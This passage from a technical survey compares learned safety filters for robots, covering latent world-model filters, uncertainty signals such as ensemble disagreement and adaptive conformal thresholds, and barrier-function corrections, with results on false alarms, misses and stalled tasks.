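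Tabbara and colleagues describe such filters as overly conservative, but false alarms probably did not cause all of the lost successes. The task policy had learned to reach the goal without regard for hazards. Without a filter, it succeeded in every run but spent 61 time steps per episode in hazards. A filter that prevented such runs would lower the success rate even if it never refused a safe action.

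They also trained an encoder from scratch on the safety value alone, much like the separate encoder in the maze. When a humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand, the filter using this encoder reduced violations from 4.98 to 2.82 per episode but cut the success rate from 36% to 2%. The best of the adjusted encoders had 0.42 violations per episode and a 44% success rate. A separate safety encoder therefore does not guarantee low conservatism, and starting from an encoder already trained on many images may work better.

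Explicit safety information can also make the task policy less cautious. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes a program trained to cross a small grid-world island without entering the water. After early penalties, it learned to rate every square as dangerous and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start. When its input also included the distance to the nearest water, it learned to reach the goal. In the full method, a separate network learns from experience how many steps away a failure is likely to be, and its output is added to the policy's input.

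### When the camera does not show the danger

In the maze, the images showed the block but the encoder discarded it. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies dangers that the images don't show in time. It distinguishes an estimation gap, where the robot's observations don't reveal whether the present state is safe, from a prediction gap, where the robot can recognise a failure once it has happened but can't foresee it.

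Their simplest example of an estimation gap is a simulated car that may drive onto a hot plate but must leave before it overheats. An ordinary camera shows the damage only after the car has left the plate, while an infrared camera shows the heat all along. The researchers trained one filter on ordinary images alone and another on both ordinary and infrared images. For the present state, the first had a false alarm rate of about 14% and a miss rate of about 5%. The second had rates of about 4% and 1%.

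The backup policy also drove the car off the plate in time when it had infrared images, but without them it kept the car on the plate, and the car overheated. The damage became visible in the training images only after a car had left the plate, so the policy had learned to avoid images of failure by staying on it.

To detect such gaps before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate how much an observation reduces uncertainty about the safety label:

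share of uncertainty removed = (H − L) / H

Here H is the uncertainty when only the overall share of unsafe cases is known, and L is the average logarithmic loss of a simple classifier applied to the encoder's output. This loss penalizes the classifier more when it is confidently wrong. A result of 0 means that the classifier predicts no better than the overall share does, and a result of 1 means that it leaves no uncertainty. For the simulated car, the result was 0.18 with ordinary images and 0.91 with infrared ones. The classifier was 86% accurate with ordinary images and 98% accurate with infrared ones, so accuracy alone would have made the ordinary images look fairly adequate.

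The measure is a lower bound, so a low result may mean either that the observation lacks the information or that a simple classifier could not extract it. The measure also does not capture how quickly the hidden quantity changes, and *Latent Safety Filters* shows that this matters for guarantees. A hidden quantity that settles by itself requires a limited safety margin, while one that can grow without limit may rule out any guarantee.

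### Infrared images used only in training

Kim and colleagues tested an estimation gap on a real Franka arm holding a pan of wax over a hot plate. The task policy kept the pan there, and the filter had to lift it before the wax overheated, which they defined as an average brightness above 0.75 in the infrared image. They ran three filters 20 times each. One received only ordinary images, but its world model had also learned to reconstruct the matching infrared images.

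| Images the filter receives | Images the model learned to reconstruct | Pan lifted | Brightness when the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 15% | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Ordinary and infrared | Ordinary and infrared | 100% | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary and infrared | 100% | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

Infrared images in training were enough to teach the backup policy to lift the pan, even though the robot had no infrared camera when it ran. But the model still removed only 0.15 of the uncertainty about how hot the wax was at a given moment, about the same as the model trained without infrared. The filter therefore had a working backup policy but poor information about when to use it.

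When the filter had infrared images only in training, it intervened earlier and less consistently than when it had infrared input. On average it intervened when the brightness was about 0.23 below the limit, compared with about 0.05, and the brightness at which it did so varied three times as much. In a kitchen or a factory, many of these early lifts would be false alarms, because the pan could safely have stayed on the plate for longer.

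### A bottle that might be empty

To study a prediction gap, Kim and colleagues used an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. The task policy tilted the bottle, and more than five grains on the table counted as a spill. A camera-only model could recognise spilled rice but had little evidence beforehand of whether any would come out. A second model also received readings from a touch sensor.

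The two models looked almost equally good on recorded sequences. Both missed about 6% of the spills, and the false alarm rate was zero for the model with touch and 0.4% for the other. In the few cases where they disagreed, the model with touch was right about three times out of four, and its errors were all missed spills.

The researchers then collected 50 spills and used conformal calibration to set each filter's threshold so that it would miss about 12% of spills. The filter with touch accepted actions with a predicted spill risk below 24%. The camera-only filter had to refuse any action with a predicted risk of 2% or more, because its model had predicted very low risks for some of the actions that caused spills. The researchers then ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

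| Filter | Tilts accepted, full bottle (misses) | Tilts refused, empty bottle (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 40% |

Calibration made the two filters equally safe with a full bottle, but it left the camera-only filter with twice as many false alarms as the filter that used touch. The camera-only filter refused 86% of tilts with a full bottle and 82% with an empty one, so its decisions barely depended on whether the bottle was full. The filter that used touch still refused two in five harmless tilts. The aggregate error rates on recorded sequences showed neither the gap between the filters nor how often both refused harmless tilts.

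### A better encoder or another sensor

An encoder can only keep or discard information that the sensors capture. Mootz and colleagues point out that two situations that produce the same observation have the same latent under every encoder. A separate safety encoder could recover the block in the maze because the block was in the images, but no encoder could recover the contents of an opaque bottle from an image that looks the same whether the bottle is full or empty.

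Engineers can check which case they face by applying the scene-pair test to the raw observations. If a safe scene and an unsafe one produce different sensor readings but nearly the same latent, a better encoder may reduce the false alarms. If the sensor readings match, neither retraining the encoder on those readings nor using a larger classifier can help. Including past readings in the observation can sometimes make up for a missing sensor, though. A robot that remembers how long a pan has been on the plate has some evidence of its temperature, even if the current image shows none.

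*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) calculates limits on how well any policy can perform with a given sensor. The limits depend on how much the readings reveal about the situation and how well the robot could do without them. In one simulation, a robot had to choose one of ten fixed motions to get past six randomly placed obstacles. Its depth sensor measured distance along only five rays, and the calculated limit, which holds with 95% confidence, was that no policy using this sensor could avoid a collision more than 79% of the time. A neural network with a 50-ray sensor managed about 86%. The robot always had to move. A filter with the five-ray sensor could prevent more collisions by keeping the robot still, but it would also stop the robot in front of gaps it could have passed through safely.

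## Adjusting caution when the robot's model is wrong

A filter with a good sensor and a good encoder can still fail if its world model predicts the wrong outcome. Suppose the cart from the earlier examples rolls onto a wet floor, where its brakes slow it by only 1 m/s² instead of 2. At 2 m/s it now needs 2.00 m to stop, but a safety value learned on dry floors is based on a stopping distance of 1.00 m. When the cart is 1.50 m from the wall, the learned value is +0.50 and the correct one is −0.50. A filter with its threshold at zero lets the cart coast until the gap is 1.00 m. The backup policy then brakes at full force, but the cart still hits the wall at 1.4 m/s.

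A threshold of 1.00 would have prevented this crash, but the filter would also stop slow carts on dry floors. At 1 m/s, it would start braking 1.25 m from the wall, although the cart needs only 0.25 m to stop. Researchers therefore look for a signal that the model is wrong, so that the filter can be more cautious only then.

In a learned filter, a wrong model also damages the backup policy. If the model predicts that a dangerous action is harmless, the maximum over actions in the training target selects that action. The network then learns too high a value, and the backup policy learns to use the dangerous action as an escape. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) points out that such errors can start in the encoder, in the prediction of the next latent or in the decoder that turns latents back into images, and that early errors spread to later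 stages. The block missing from the maze latents was an encoder error, and the wet floor causes a prediction error.

### UNISafe: treating the unfamiliar as a failure

Seo and colleagues built UNISafe, a filter that counts a transition (a latent and the action taken from it) as a failure if the world model has had too little data to predict it reliably.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from inherent noise, so it remains even with unlimited data. For example, a tilted block sometimes slides and sometimes sticks. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that arises when the training data contain too few similar transitions. Only epistemic uncertainty suggests that a hazard may be missing from the data, so UNISafe tries to measure it separately.

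It does so with an ensemble, a group of five to ten small networks that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. Each network predicts the next latent and how much that latent is likely to vary. Where data are plentiful, the networks learn similar predictions. Elsewhere, nothing forces them to agree. The disagreement score is

disagreement = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the single predictions

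Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. The version that UNISafe uses has an exact formula. For two networks that predict a single number with the same standard deviation σ and with means a distance d apart, it gives

disagreement = −log[(1 + exp(−d² / 4σ²)) / 2]

If the two networks' means are 1 apart and σ is 0.1, the score is 0.69, the highest possible for two networks. If σ is 1, the same difference scores only 0.12, because both networks predict a lot of noise. The score is zero when the predictions are identical, however noisy they are. A simpler measure, which Seo and colleagues call total uncertainty, is the variance of the means alone, which is the same for both values of σ.

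UNISafe then changes the margin from which it learns the safety value:

new margin = min{ margin, κ · (ε − disagreement) }

Here ε is the disagreement threshold and κ is a positive constant. A transition with disagreement above ε gets a negative margin, just as a toppled block does, so the backup policy learns to steer away from it in advance.

The score must cover the action as well as the latent, because a wrong prediction often looks familiar, as when the simulated car appeared to jump to a safe spot. In one test, Seo and colleagues trained a car's filter on 1,000 runs that never entered two forbidden strips. A detector that checked only whether the predicted latent looked familiar led to a miss rate of 44%. Using ensemble disagreement instead led to a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 7%.

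### Setting the disagreement threshold

Steps within a run resemble one another, so Seo and colleagues calibrate the threshold ε on whole held-out runs, using 100 for their block task. In each run they found the level that 95% of the disagreement scores stay below, then set ε to the 96th smallest of these 100 levels. If a new run is exchangeable with the held-out ones, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of its steps score above ε.

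This procedure limits false alarms on familiar transitions. It can't limit misses, because that would require examples of transitions that aren't in the data. Using the highest disagreement in each run would have limited false alarms more strictly, but the thresholds were too high to catch many unfamiliar transitions.

Error rates depend heavily on the threshold. On the simulated car, lowering it by 0.3 increased the false alarm rate from 7% to 15%, and raising it by 0.3 increased the miss rate from 5% to 56%.

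UNISafe helps most when data are scarce. In another car test, the data were 1,000 expert runs that avoided every unsafe state, plus some random runs. With 50 random runs, UNISafe had a miss rate of 5%, compared with 30% for the original latent filter of Nakamura and colleagues. With 500, the two filters were equally accurate.

### Plucking a block from a stack

Seo and colleagues compared several uncertainty measures on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, leaving the top block on the bottom one. They ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

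| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Incompletion | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe, disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe, highest expected noise | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| UNISafe, density estimate | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| CQL (pessimistic loss) | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
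| COMBO (pessimistic loss) | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |

Disagreement and total uncertainty prevented about the same number of failures. The difference of two percentage points is within the noise for 1,000 runs. But total uncertainty left 28% of runs unfinished, compared with 8% for disagreement. Total uncertainty includes the inherent randomness of blocks rubbing against each other as well as gaps in the data, so the filter overrode half of all steps.

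CQL and COMBO lower the value of actions the data do not cover, without measuring uncertainty. CQL learns from recordings alone, while COMBO also uses runs the world model generates. COMBO overrode more steps than any other filter, yet the robot failed as often as with no filter. Seo and colleagues explain that a pessimistic loss distorts the value, so that zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Choosing a new threshold for these filters from calibration data could not restore the boundary. Tabbara and Sibai's pessimistic filter did better in navigation, so the weakness may depend on the task.

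UNISafe's effect on incompletions also depends on the task policy. With a policy that imitates 200 safe runs, UNISafe reduced failures from 44% to 15% but raised incompletions from 4% to 28%.

The researchers also tested UNISafe on a real arm that removes blocks from a Jenga tower. They replayed 50 recorded movements that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with the original latent filter. Because the test used only movements known to cause a collapse, it measures misses but not false alarms. If even the backup action produces too much disagreement, UNISafe can halt the robot so that a person can step in. UNISafe kept working when the target block had a new colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

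### When the networks agree on a wrong prediction

Disagreement between the networks reveals an error only if they make different errors. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four simulated control tasks, such as running and balancing a pole, using the same type of world model as UNISafe. The model predicted 50 steps ahead without new images, and the researchers then ran the same actions in the simulator to measure the error.

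The prediction error grew as the runs went on, but disagreement between the networks did not. In runs that started from familiar states, disagreement stayed low. In runs that started from unfamiliar states, it began high and quickly fell to the same level. The predicted runs had drifted back towards latents that were common in the training data, where the networks agree.

A safety value is less vulnerable to this drift than a sum of rewards, because it keeps the lowest margin, and one transition above the threshold is enough to make it negative. Small errors can still add up to a large one without any transition crossing the threshold. Ensemble disagreement can also miss an error completely. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes a simulated car whose world model lost track of obstacles when predicting ahead. There, disagreement detected the obstacles with an AUROC of 0.52, about chance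 level.

### ACoFi: moving the threshold during a run

Huriot and colleagues leave the training unchanged and adjust the threshold while the robot is running. Their filter, ACoFi, checks each of its scores one step later. The value network gives each action a score, Q, before the robot takes it. After the next image arrives, the filter recomputes the training target for that action, R, using the state the robot actually reached. If R is lower than Q, the action turned out less safe than the network had estimated, and the error score is the difference. Otherwise, the error score is zero.

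ACoFi adds an allowance q, taken from past error scores, to the threshold:

threshold = q + γε + (1 − γ) · current margin

Here ε is the safety value that the next state should have, and γ is the discount factor. To set q, ACoFi uses a method that Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Unlike split conformal calibration, adaptive conformal inference does not need exchangeable data, because it corrects itself after every step:

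new α = α + λ · (target − error)

The error is 1 if the latest error score exceeded q and 0 otherwise. The filter then sets q so that a fraction of about 1 − α of past scores lie at or below it. Huriot and colleagues use a target of 0.2 and a λ of 0.05 in their car test, so each error lowers α by 0.04 and each step without an error raises it by 0.01.

In this invented example, α starts at 0.20, and the four highest of the 19 past scores are 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90. The allowance is the 16th smallest score, 0.30.

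| Step | Error score | q before | Error? | New α | New q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | yes | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | no | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | no | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | no | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | no | 0.20 | 0.30 |

One unexpectedly bad step raises the threshold by 0.20, and four accurate steps bring it back down. If the errors continued, α would reach zero within five steps. ACoFi would then make q infinite and hand control to the backup policy.

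### What the ACoFi guarantee covers

α can't fall much below zero, because the allowance then becomes infinite and further errors are impossible. This limits the number of errors whatever the data look like. With a target of 0.2 and a λ of 0.05, the number of errors is always less than five above a fifth of the number of steps, so there can be at most 204 errors in 1,000 steps. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. The errors could still cluster when the robot is close to an obstacle.

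The theorem compares the value network with a target that comes from the same network, so it bounds errors relative to the learned value, not actual failures such as collisions. If the network learned from a wrong world model, Q and R can match and both be wrong. Huriot and colleagues call the result a "soft safety guarantee" and assume that errors in the learned value tend to accompany real changes in safety.

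One test of ACoFi used a simulated car that had to drive past two obstacles to a goal five times. The value network was trained with constant speed and exact steering, but the test randomly varied the speed, the steering or both. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps. A low-value step is one where the learned value fell below the required level.

| Condition | Low-value steps, fixed threshold | Low-value steps, ACoFi | Overridden steps, fixed threshold | Overridden steps, ACoFi |
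|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Random steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both random | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

Every run reached all five goals, and ACoFi lengthened the runs by at most about 2%. When conditions matched training, it made 12 extra overrides per run to avoid about one low-value step, so many of those overrides were probably false alarms.

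The other test, CarGoal, was harder. A simulated car had 1,000 steps to reach as many goals as it could among fixed and movable obstacles. The averages below come from 25 runs per filter.

| Filter | Goals reached | Low-value steps | Overridden steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.92 | 287 | 0 |
| Fixed threshold | 1.16 | 140 | 435 |
| ACoFi, target 0.5 | 0.96 | 54 | 438 |
| ACoFi, target 0.4 | 1.32 | 44 | 416 |
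| ACoFi, target 0.3 | 0.92 | 40 | 420 |
| ACoFi, target 0.2 | 1.20 | 36 | 424 |
| ACoFi, target 0.1 | 0.80 | 20 | 463 |

The fixed threshold had already reduced the average number of goals reached from 5.92 to 1.16, so the adaptive threshold did not cause most of the loss. With ACoFi the average ranged from 0.80 to 1.32, with no clear trend as the target became stricter. ACoFi also cut low-value steps by more than 60% with a similar number of overrides, so it seems to have timed them better. Both kinds of filter kept the backup policy in control for over 40% of the run, which left less time to reach goals. Some of the lost goals may have been impossible to reach safely, since the unfiltered car spent 29% of its steps in low-value states.

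Both tests measure safety with the learned value rather than by counting collisions, so they would not reveal cases where the value itself was wrong.

### Cao and Bansal: comparing predictions with observations

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, measure the world model's error directly. At each step, their filter does the following:

1. It encodes the new camera image and measures the distance between this latent and the one that the world model had predicted.
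2. It adds the distance to its record of past errors and updates a radius by adaptive conformal inference. With their target of 0.2, about 80% of errors should fall within the radius.
3. It predicts the latent that the task policy's next action would lead to.
4. It searches the latents within the radius of that prediction for the lowest safety value.
5. If this lowest value is above the threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

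Suppose the predicted latent has a safety value of 0.40, the value falls by 0.30 per unit of distance towards danger, and the threshold is 0.15. The lowest value within a radius of 0.5 is 0.25, so the filter accepts the action, but if the radius is 1.0, the lowest value drops to 0.10 and the filter rejects it. Far from any hazard, the value hardly changes between neighbouring latents, so even a large radius has little effect. ACoFi's allowance instead raises the threshold by the same amount wherever the robot is.

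A cap on the radius keeps the search from reaching latents that don't correspond to anything real. Cao and Bansal set the cap from whole held-out runs, much as UNISafe sets its disagreement threshold. The filter is most cautious at the start of a run, when it uses the full cap because it has no recent errors to learn from.

Cao and Bansal's theorem bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for their simulated arm, there is a 95% probability that this happens on at most 32% of steps in a 1,000-step run, or 47% in a 100-step run. The theorem assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the held-out ones. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail once the filter intervenes, because the held-out runs may contain no recovery actions. They also state that the method provides no formal safety guarantee.

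### A slippery patch

To show how the other signals can fail, Cao and Bansal simulated a car entering a slippery patch where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The world model had learned from 1,500 runs without the patch, so it underestimated how far the car would travel at each step.

UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The car's position, heading and steering were all familiar, so the networks all made the same wrong prediction. A map of the scores showed no difference between the inside and outside of the patch. ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch, because R was at least as high as Q. Its threshold did not rise in time, and the car crashed. The prediction error, however, rose sharply at the edge of the patch. The radius grew, the lowest value within it fell, and the backup policy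 steered the car clear.

This case shows that the two other signals can miss a wrong model, but it doesn't show how often they do. Prediction error can also come too late. While the cart coasts across the wet floor, a model trained on dry floors predicts its motion correctly. The error appears only when the backup policy brakes, and by then the cart can't stop. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive.

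### A vase and a tomato

Cao and Bansal then compared the filters on a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. They trained the world model on 3,000 runs, 1,286 of which ended in failure. Some tests used the model with its natural errors. In others, they made its predictions worse by changing the length of its time step or giving it camera images up to four steps old.

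With only natural errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. With the added errors, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the original latent filter or ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures in those conditions, but it often left the task unfinished. Its disagreement score repeatedly crossed the threshold, so the backup policy kept taking over and the arm eventually stalled. Cao and Bansal suggest that manipulation involves so many different contacts that the networks often disagree. UNISafe also left 28% of block-plucking runs unfinished with the same type of imitation-learning policy as theirs, so the stalling is not unique to their set-up.

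Incompletions also rose with Cao and Bansal's own filter, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume after an override. They argue that an incompletion is less serious than a failure, because a failure is irreversible, while an unfinished run does no damage and the robot can continue. That is reasonable for a robot handling a vase, but less so for a vehicle in traffic, where stopping can itself be dangerous.

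They also tested the filters on a real arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions with each of four filters, 480 runs in total. They used the failed throws to measure how many failures each filter prevented, and the successful ones to measure how often it spoiled a good throw.

In familiar conditions, all four filters prevented many failed throws. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many failures, but the original latent filter and ACoFi prevented few. When the images were ten steps old (about two-thirds of a second), the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters. Old images still look familiar, which probably explains why UNISafe's disagreement score stayed low.

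Cao and Bansal report that their filter preserved task completion across their experiments. However, the real-robot test replayed recorded movements, which continue whatever the filter does, so it could not show whether UNISafe would stall. Because it searches for the lowest value, the new filter also takes longer to run. It needed about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the others, but this was still fast enough to control the arm 15 times a second.

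### Which outcomes to include in the worst case

A filter that plans for the worst outcome within a radius can raise many false alarms if the radius includes impossible outcomes. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) studied this problem with a filter called LUCID. It learns the safety value by assuming the worst plausible outcome at every predicted step.

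LUCID measures how far an altered prediction departs from the range of outcomes likely under the world model, rather than the straight-line distance between latents. It also penalises latents that look unlike the training data. The researchers calibrated the limits on both using held-out runs, then removed or changed one part of the method at a time. They used two simulated cars, one whose steering randomly reversed and one that drifted at random.

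| Outcomes considered | Reversing steering: false alarms | Reversing steering: misses | Drift: false alarms | Drift: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction only | 0.6% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| LUCID | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Half the radius | 1.1% | 13.6% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Twice the radius | 12.6% | 2.2% | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| No check for unfamiliar latents | 38.1% | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
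| Straight-line distance | 79.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 25.0% |

Even with a calibrated radius, straight-line distance gave a false alarm rate of 79% for one car and a miss rate of 25% for the other. In latent space, a physically impossible outcome can lie closer than a common one.

Cao and Bansal's filter also uses straight-line distance, and they accept that some of the latents it includes may be impossible. This probably affects their filter less than LUCID, because their filter applies the worst case only once per decision, to a value learned in the ordinary way. LUCID applies it at every predicted step, so exaggerations can build up.

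Excessive caution does not always prevent failures. In a simulated task where an arm had to slide one block onto another, the filter without its check for unfamiliar latents succeeded in none of the runs with one task policy and still failed in 43%. With the check, LUCID succeeded in 73% and failed in 19%. On a real arm serving a fried egg from a spatula, LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

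### Choosing a signal

The three signals lead to false alarms and misses in different situations.

| Filter | Signal | Likely false alarms | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNISafe | Disagreement between networks | Unfamiliar but harmless actions | Networks that share the same wrong prediction |
| ACoFi | Drop from the estimated value to the updated one | Errors in the value network during safe driving | A value and a target that are wrong in the same way |
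| Cao and Bansal | Distance between predicted and observed latents | Harmless events that are hard to predict | Errors that appear only when it is too late to recover |

Huriot and colleagues criticise UNISafe for keeping robots out of unfamiliar areas even when these are safe. But unlike ACoFi and the filter of Cao and Bansal, UNISafe can respond to an unfamiliar action before the robot takes it, which helps when the first mistake is irreversible, as with a Jenga tower. The other two need at least one bad step before they become more cautious, so they suit errors that persist for a while before they cause harm, such as a change in speed or a camera delay.

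Prediction error doesn't distinguish noise from a lack of knowledge. In the tomato test, it spiked when the tomato bounced as the arm grasped the dustpan, although nothing had gone wrong. It also can't be used to detect a hazard that the latent leaves out, such as the cart's approach to the end of the track in the cart-and-pole example.

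## What the robot does after a refusal

The consequences of a false alarm depend on what the robot does instead of the refused action. If the filter only slows a movement, the robot may lose a fraction of a second. If a backup policy takes over completely, the robot may never finish the job, as with the simulated arm that stalled under UNISafe's repeated overrides. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when a robot is holding a bottle or standing in traffic.

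*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares four overrides for the same refusal rule. The robot can hold its position, retreat from the hazard, or take the first acceptable action from a fixed list that begins with scaled versions of the proposed one. It can also search for a small correction that makes the proposed action acceptable, and hold if it finds none.

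### Switching and correcting

Most of the filters described so far switch between the task policy and the backup policy. A control barrier function, like the one that Tabbara and Sibai trained, allows smaller changes. Wherever its score B is positive, at least one action must satisfy

B(next state) ≥ α · B(current state)

Here α is at least 0 and less than 1. With α = 0.9, the score may fall by at most 10% per step, so it can approach zero but never become negative. The filter looks for the closest safe action:

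executed action = the action a that minimises ‖a − proposed action‖, subject to B(next state after a) ≥ α · B(current state)

An exact safety value can serve as B. By the safety Bellman equation, a state's value is never higher than the best value among its possible next states. The safest action therefore never lowers the value, so it satisfies the condition whenever the value is positive.

The table compares a switching filter with a threshold of zero and a barrier filter with α = 0.9, using the cart from the earlier examples. The cart moves at 2 m/s, its task policy commands it to coast, and each filter runs every 0.1 s.

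| Gap to the wall | Safety value | Switching filter | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 m | 2.00 | coast | coast |
| 2.00 m | 1.00 | coast | brake at 1.0 m/s² |
| 1.50 m | 0.50 | coast | brake at 1.5 m/s² |
| 1.20 m | 0.20 | brake at 2.0 m/s² | brake at 1.8 m/s² |

The barrier filter intervenes much earlier but brakes gradually. At 2.00 m, coasting for another step would still be safe, so changing that action is technically a false alarm. Counting false alarms or interventions would therefore make the barrier filter look worse than the switching filter, even though its early corrections are mild.

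### Correcting a robot arm from camera images

In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) built a barrier filter for the open bag of Skittles. They found that the original latent filter's value function was unsuitable for a barrier filter.

Because the margin classifier scores nearly all safe states alike, the safety value stays flat until shortly before a failure and then drops suddenly. Where the value is flat, the filter can't use it to compare the safety of two actions, so it has no basis for a small, early correction. The researchers added a training penalty that limits how steeply the margin changes between safe and failed latents, using the same yes-or-no labels. In a simulated car test, the largest change in the margin from one step to the next fell from 1.2 to 0.17, and the classifier was as accurate as before.

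They also prove a bound on the steepness of the value:

steepness of the value ≤ steepness of the margin × max{1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γL)}

L is the largest factor by which one time step can multiply the difference between two states, and the proof requires γL to be below 1. This condition is strict, because at the γ of 0.995 that Nakamura and colleagues used on the real arm, differences must grow by less than about 0.5% per time step. They conclude that a smooth value requires a smooth margin, but an upper bound shows only that a smooth margin is sufficient. They acknowledge that contact between objects can make the bound weak and that the assumptions may not hold in a latent space.

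The second problem is that the value network learns mainly from the backup policy's actions, but a barrier filter must score actions close to the task policy's. The new method therefore takes half of its imagined training runs from each policy. At run time, the filter samples up to 7,600 actions, discards those that violate the barrier condition, and executes the remaining action closest to the one the task policy proposed. This takes about 10 milliseconds. If no action remains, the backup policy takes over.

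In the car test, the barrier filter and a switching filter with the same smooth margin both prevented every collision in 100 runs. When they intervened, the barrier filter changed the steering command by 1.1 on average and the switching filter by 2.0, on a scale from −2 to 2, which is the 45% reduction the paper reports. A switching filter with the older margin changed the command by only 1.5, so the reduction compared with that filter is about a quarter.

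The effect on task completion was clearer on the real arm. Its task policy had learned from demonstrations of both safe and unsafe grasps. The researchers ran each filter 20 times from each of three starting positions. Without a filter, the policy was consistently unsafe from one position, consistently safe from another and inconsistent from the third. A stall is a run in which the arm spills nothing but never lifts the bag.

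| Filter | Success, unsafe start | Success, safe start | Success, mixed start | All runs: spill | All runs: stall | All runs: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 15% | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 10% | 100% | 5% | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, older margin | 0% | 100% | 15% | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, smooth margin | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter and the barrier filter with the smooth margin both prevented all the spills. The arm lifted the bag no more often with the switching filter than without a filter, but the barrier filter doubled the success rate. In a separate test with a fixed diagonal lift, the barrier filter removed the unsafe part of the movement and let the arm slide the bag along the table, while the switching filter allowed little movement in any direction.

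Most of the refusals that led to stalls were probably correct, because the unfiltered policy usually spilled the sweets from those positions. But a filter responds to false alarms with the same override, so they could stall the arm too.

### When a correction makes the policy fail

Even the best filter in that test left the arm stalled in 60% of runs from the mixed starting position. Nakamura and colleagues explain that the filter's corrections sometimes moved the arm into situations that the task policy had not learned to handle.

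*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger effect when robots worked around moving obstacles. The robots used diffusion policies, which learn from demonstrations to turn random noise into short action sequences. A conventional barrier filter pushed the robot off its intended path and into unfamiliar states, from which the policy often failed to recover.

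The PACS filter keeps the robot on its path and changes only its speed. It repeatedly checks whether the robot could continue for a moment and still stop safely, however a nearby person or object might move. If not, the robot brakes along the same path. The task policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing down does not make its inputs unfamiliar.

In three simulated tasks where contact was forbidden, the robot succeeded in 4% of runs with the barrier filter and 69% with PACS. With the same motion planner but no safety stops, it succeeded in 70%. A real arm sorting blocks beside a person succeeded in 43% of runs with the barrier filter and 80% with PACS. The unfiltered policy succeeded in 77% of runs but violated the safety limits at some point in every one.

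These results are consistent with those for the bag. A person's hand usually moves out of the way, so the robot can wait and then continue as planned. Lifting an open bag by the wrong end would probably spill the sweets at any speed, so the arm has to change its path. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles. They leave stationary obstacles, which would require a new plan, to future work.

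### Stalling and rapid switching

A stall can continue indefinitely because the task policy usually receives no signal that the filter has refused its action. Suppose the cart must stop at a loading point 0.15 m from the wall, but its filter refuses any action that leads to a safety value of 0.20 or less. The loading point is safe because a stationary cart there has a value of 0.15. But once the cart is standing 0.20 m from the wall, the filter refuses every forward movement. The camera image stays the same, so the task policy proposes the same movement again.

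If the backup policy only brakes, the cart stays stopped forever. If it backs the cart away from the wall, the filter allows the cart to move forward again but soon refuses it at the same point, so the two policies alternate and the cart rocks back and forth. A barrier filter with the same buffer of 0.20 would prevent the rocking by bringing the cart to a gentle stop, but the cart still could not reach the loading point. Only a lower threshold or a more accurate value function would let it finish its task.

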